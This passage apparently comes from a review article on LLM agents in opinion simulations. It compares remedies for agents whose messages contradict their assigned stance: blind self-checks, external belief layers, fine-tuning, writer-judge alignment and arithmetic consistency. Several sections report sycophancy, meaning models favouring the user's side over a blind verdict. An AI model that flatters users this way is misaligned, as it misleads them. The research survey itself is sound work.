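A researcher could test whether a stated reason caused a change in stance by changing what the agent reads. Suppose an agent moves from right to neutral and credits a friend's argument about background checks. The researcher could restore the agent's earlier record and run the update 50 times with the friend's full message and 50 times with that argument removed. If the agent moves to neutral 30 times in the first set and 10 in the second, the argument probably contributed to the change. If it moves about 30 times in both, the agent's explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, even though it fits the new stance and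 would pass the stance question.

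## Which other remedies have been tried?

The self-check uses the same model to form the opinion, write the text and judge whether the two match. Other researchers have hidden information from the judge, stored the opinion outside the model, trained the model, or corrected its answers by arithmetic. Most of their experiments concern related problems, such as sycophancy or contradictory answers to reworded questions. Only the work on storing the opinion outside the model compares an agent's opinion with the text it writes.

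### Hiding the stance from the judge

In Piao and colleagues' self-check, the model sees the recorded stance when it judges a message. In a blind check, the model would infer the stance from the message alone, and the program would compare the result with the record. This would also take one extra call per draft, but the model couldn't pass every draft by answering "yes".

Telling the model to disregard the stance probably wouldn't work as well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared ignoring a person's race and gender with not having that information. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that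 mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer in log-odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version further down the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

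Some instructions reduced the average gap between groups, but all of them moved the individual answers further from the blind ones.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the researchers supplied a properly redacted prompt and the copy's reply, the final answers came closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group. When left to do this themselves, the models called a copy in at most 35 percent of cases, and most of Qwen's redacted prompts revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. An opinion simulation avoids this problem because the program keeps the stance in a separate field and can omit it.

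In a second test, the models judged 60 disputes between a user and another person after seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Qwen showed a similar gap, 94 percent against 89. Its published overall rate is 85 percent, which is lower than both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. A simulation can keep the model from overruling a blind copy if the program makes the final comparison and never shows the model the copy's reading.

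The researcher would still have to decide how closely the reading must match the label. Requiring an exact match would reject a message from an agent on the right that reads as moderate right, which favours blunt messages. Allowing a difference of one category would let through a moderate-left agent's plea for neutrality. Either rule would catch a Republican agent that clearly endorses the Democrats, unless the reader makes the same mistake as the writer.

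For an opinion update, the program could hide the new stance and ask which side the received messages support. An agent that moved left after a conservative message would fail this check. An agent that moved away from a position because of a bad argument for it would also fail, although people sometimes react that way.

### Storing the opinion outside the model

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) does not let the language model choose opinions. The program stores each agent's opinion as a probability *b* in favour of one of two stances. When an agent speaks, the program turns *b* into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model writes one or two sentences from that phrase. In a separate call, a model reads the sentences without seeing the phrase and returns a number *e* between 0 and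 1 for how strongly they support the first stance. The program uses this blind reading to update the listeners' opinions, not to reject the message.

Behind each opinion are two counts, α for the first stance and β for the second, with *b* = α / (α + β). They start at α₀ and β₀. After each message, the program computes

α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + *e*

β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − *e*).

The agent is more stubborn when the sum of its starting counts, κ = α₀ + β₀, is larger, because each message adds only 1 to the total. The factor γ, which Akbar and colleagues set to 0.7, makes earlier messages fade but leaves the starting counts intact. Without fading (γ = 1), the starting opinion would gradually lose its influence, and every connected population would end up agreeing.

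For example, suppose an agent starts at 0.8 and hears only messages with *e* = 0.2. The rule gives these opinions:

| Stubbornness κ | After one message | After many messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Akbar and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In them, 20 agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. To test whether an observer could recover κ from the agents' behaviour, they set κ to seven values from 0.5 to 32 and estimated it from how far each listener moved. The estimates were in the right order for every model but mostly too low. A κ of 32 was estimated at 25 to 30, and a κ of 1 at 0.3 to 0.5.

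The perfect order is not very surprising, because the program computes every update from κ and each value of κ was double the one before. If Akbar and colleagues had used the number *e* that the listener received, the calculation would have returned κ exactly. They used the speaker's stored opinion instead, so the errors in the recovered κ show how much the opinion changes when it is communicated in language.

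The correlation between the speaker's stored opinion and the opinion read from its message was 0.94 to 0.97, but a high correlation can hide distortions, and each model had its own. Moderate opinions from the two GPT models read as more extreme on both sides. Llama's messages all read as somewhat more in favour of roads than the stored opinion. With Claude, a mild opinion of 0.35 was read as 0.24, while opinions in favour of rail changed little.

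Small distortions added up when the agents had almost no stubbornness (κ = 0.1). The populations started with an average opinion of 0.50 and, in theory, should have stayed near it. They ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. A model can therefore shift a whole population to one side through how it words or reads messages, even if it never picks a stance. Stubborn agents drifted less. When agents with extreme opinions had a κ of 16, individual agents' final opinions were close to the predicted ones (R² of 0.93 to 0.99).

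These figures don't show whether the writer or the reader caused the distortion. Akbar and colleagues suggest testing this by having one model read another's messages. Their data could also show how often individual messages argued for the wrong side, which can't be determined from the averages.

The method removes two of the problems in Piao and colleagues' simulation. An unlucky word can't turn a Republican agent into a Democrat, because the program calculates the new opinion. An agent's bad message also doesn't enter its own next update, though it still influences all the other agents. Each message needs two model calls, one to write it and one to read it, and all listeners share the same reading.

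But the researcher has to decide in advance how agents change their minds. Akbar and colleagues prove that their rule can't produce a tipping point, the size at which a committed minority suddenly wins over the majority. They also chose a fictional topic so the models would have no strong view of it. Party support would be a harder test of whether the text follows the record.

### Training a model on one person's answers

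A researcher can also train the model to hold the opinion. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American voters. Each model learned from survey answers and then predicted the same person's or party's answers to new questions. It wrote its reasons before its answer, the reverse of the order in Piao and colleagues' simulation.

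In the full version, the model first learned from example arguments. It then practised by reinforcement learning: it wrote eight replies to a question, the program scored them, and the training made the better replies more likely. The score was

*R* = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + correct.

The format term counts up to four correctly placed tags. The length term is minus the number of tokens by which the reasoning misses a target length, so being 100 tokens off lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does. "Correct" is 1 if the answer matches the survey and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on whether the reasons support the answer.

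The table gives the macro-F1 scores, in percent, for Magistral 24B, the largest of the three models. The Swiss questions allow only yes or no, while the others also allow "neutral".

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Example arguments only | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
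| Example arguments and reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Most of the improvement for the German parties came from the example arguments. The reinforcement learning made Llama 3.1 8B's predictions for American voters slightly worse, lowering its score from 42.8 to 40.7.

Berdoz and colleagues report that the reasons usually fit the answer, but they also show some that went wrong. An agent trained on a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because the material might end up in weapons. The argument supports the answer, but a Swiss politician would be unlikely to make it. Another agent, asked whether same-sex marriage is a good thing, started with equality for couples and then moved on to the need for areas free of street prostitution, so half of its reasons had nothing to do with the question.

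The trained models were also worst at recognising when an American voter would answer "neutral", and they predicted the Swiss left better than the centre or right. Berdoz and colleagues tested whether the models' political lean was responsible by reversing every Swiss answer and training Llama again. Scores rose for right-wing candidates and fell for left-wing ones, as expected if the models had a lean. But the reversed right-wing profiles still scored below the original left-wing ones, so the lean may not fully explain the gap.

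The experiment measures predicted answers and doesn't count mismatches between answers and reasons. It also requires a lot of training, up to 1,600 steps for every profile. A simulation with five stances might need only five models per issue, and the program could switch models when an agent's stance changed. But someone would first have to find suitable survey answers for each stance.

### Training the writer and the judge to agree

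If a model's judgements disagree with what it writes (the generator-validator gap), researchers can train either one to follow the other. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, mainly trained the judge to follow the writer. They took two answers and checked which one the model was more likely to write. The training then made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether that answer was correct. If *u*₁ is the log-probability of "yes" for the likelier answer and *u*₂ for the other, the training minimises

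−log σ(β(*u*₁ − *u*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

The tasks called for short answers, such as the category a word belongs to or the answer to a trivia question. Across three small models, the correlation between the writer's and the judge's scores rose by an average of 31.8 points on a 100-point scale. On trivia with Gemma 2 2B, the correlation rose from 19 to 57, but the model got much worse at the task. As a judge, it accepted 40 percent of correct answers, down from 64 percent. Its mean reciprocal rank as a writer (1 if the correct answer is always its first choice, 0.5 if it is always its second) fell from 0.53 to 0.10. The Llama models kept most of their accuracy as writers.

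Training a judge to agree with the writer makes it less useful for a self-check. If a model often writes pro-Democratic messages for right-wing agents, the training would teach it to approve of those messages, and the check would catch fewer mistakes.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* describes the opposite training, in which the writer follows the judge. One difficulty is that a correct answer can be unlikely just because few people phrase it that way. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but a model will write the first far more often. The method therefore corrects the writer's score for how common the text is:

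corrected score = log *P*(text | request for a correct answer) − log *P*(text | request for an incorrect answer).

A simpler version subtracts the log-probability of the text with no request at all.

The correction could help with vague political messages. Suppose that a general remark about staying informed has a log-probability of −60 when the prompt asks for a Republican message and −61 when it asks for one that doesn't fit a Republican. A specific conservative argument has −75 and −90. The uncorrected score prefers the vague remark, while the corrected scores are 1 and 15 and clearly favour the argument. (The numbers are invented.)

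Gemma 2 9B was tested on following instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. With the simpler correction applied both before and after training, training raised the chance that the model's score ranked a good response above a bad one from 78 to 85 percent, and raised the score's correlation with the model's own judgements from 0.36 to 0.63. With Gemma 4 31B on programming tasks, the full correction raised the chance of a correct ranking from 73 to 94 percent. But on the instruction-following test, training with the full correction left Gemma 2 at 61 percent, well below the untrained model. The judge's accuracy didn't fall in any of the reported settings.

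These scores measure how a model ranks responses that already exist. The article doesn't show that the model's own first-choice answer improves, and the other agents in a simulation read that answer. The method also assumes that the judge is better than the writer. If both confuse the two parties' economic policies, the training will strengthen the confusion.

### Making answers agree by arithmetic

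If a simulation stores opinions as numbers, a program can force them to be consistent. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied agents that report the probability of a claim after seeing their own previous answer and their neighbours' answers. They then asked about the opposite claim and replaced every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p*. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two answers should add up to 1.

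Across 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's answers for two opposite outcomes added up to 1.18 on average, rather than 1. When the prompt again included the official source on the claim, the sum fell to 0.89. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B also failed a version of the test with invented facts. For all three models, the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by simply rewording the question. Asking the same question repeatedly didn't remove the discrepancy, and reminding Qwen that the two outcomes were opposites made it worse when the prompt contained no evidence.

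Imel and Qi's remedy takes both answers, *q*₀ for the claim and *q*₁ for its opposite, and calculates

*R* = (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁) / 2.

The program uses *R* for the claim and 1 − *R* for its opposite, so the two always add up to 1. If the answers are 0.70 and 0.48, *R* is 0.61.

Making the answers consistent can make one of them less accurate. If the claim is true, the squared error, or Brier loss, is 0.09 for the first wording and 0.23 for the second, an average of 0.16. After the correction it is 0.15 for both, slightly below the earlier average but above the first wording's original loss. In general, the correction lowers the average loss by (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)² / 4, as long as the inputs stay the same.

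In a simulation, prompts change because each answer becomes part of later ones. Imel and Qi therefore ran eight agents for five rounds. With evidence in the prompt, the correction lowered the average loss for all three models, but only Gemma's final loss was lower than with the better of the two original wordings. Without the correction, Llama's final loss was 0.07 with one wording and 0.35 with the other. The better wording is a demanding baseline, because a researcher who doesn't know the truth can't tell which wording to use. The correction takes two model calls per answer.

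Imel and Qi tested numbers rather than messages. For party support, a program could run each opinion update twice, swapping the two parties throughout the record and the messages the second time, then reverse the second new stance and average it with the first. This would cancel any advantage from a party's name. But it would produce strange prompts in which Republicans campaign for progressive values, and an average can fall between two categories. It wouldn't help with the text, because a program can't average a Republican message with a Democratic one.

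### Training on relations between answers

The usual training methods score each answer separately, although a mismatch only shows up when two outputs are side by side. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train models on such relations directly. They propose a function φ that scores two prompts and their answers together, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One version of the training maximises

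*L*(θ) + λ E[φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the ordinary training objective, E is the average over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective has to stay in the formula because a model could otherwise reach perfect consistency in a useless way, such as by giving the same answer to everything.

The formula suits the problem in opinion simulations well. The first prompt would ask for a stance and the second for a supporting message, and φ would be −1 whenever the message supported a different stance. Pres and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit those descriptions. A researcher who assigns the stance needs the second, because the first would let the agent change its assigned stance to match a message that contradicted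 it.

Their argument is about language models in general, and their examples include sycophancy and factual consistency. They also warn that training for consistency can increase sycophancy, and cite an experiment with specially prepared models in which it did. In an opinion simulation, the effect would depend largely on which pairs of answers φ compares. If φ rewarded an agent for keeping the same stance before and after a conversation, the agent would learn to ignore good arguments as well as irrelevant ones.
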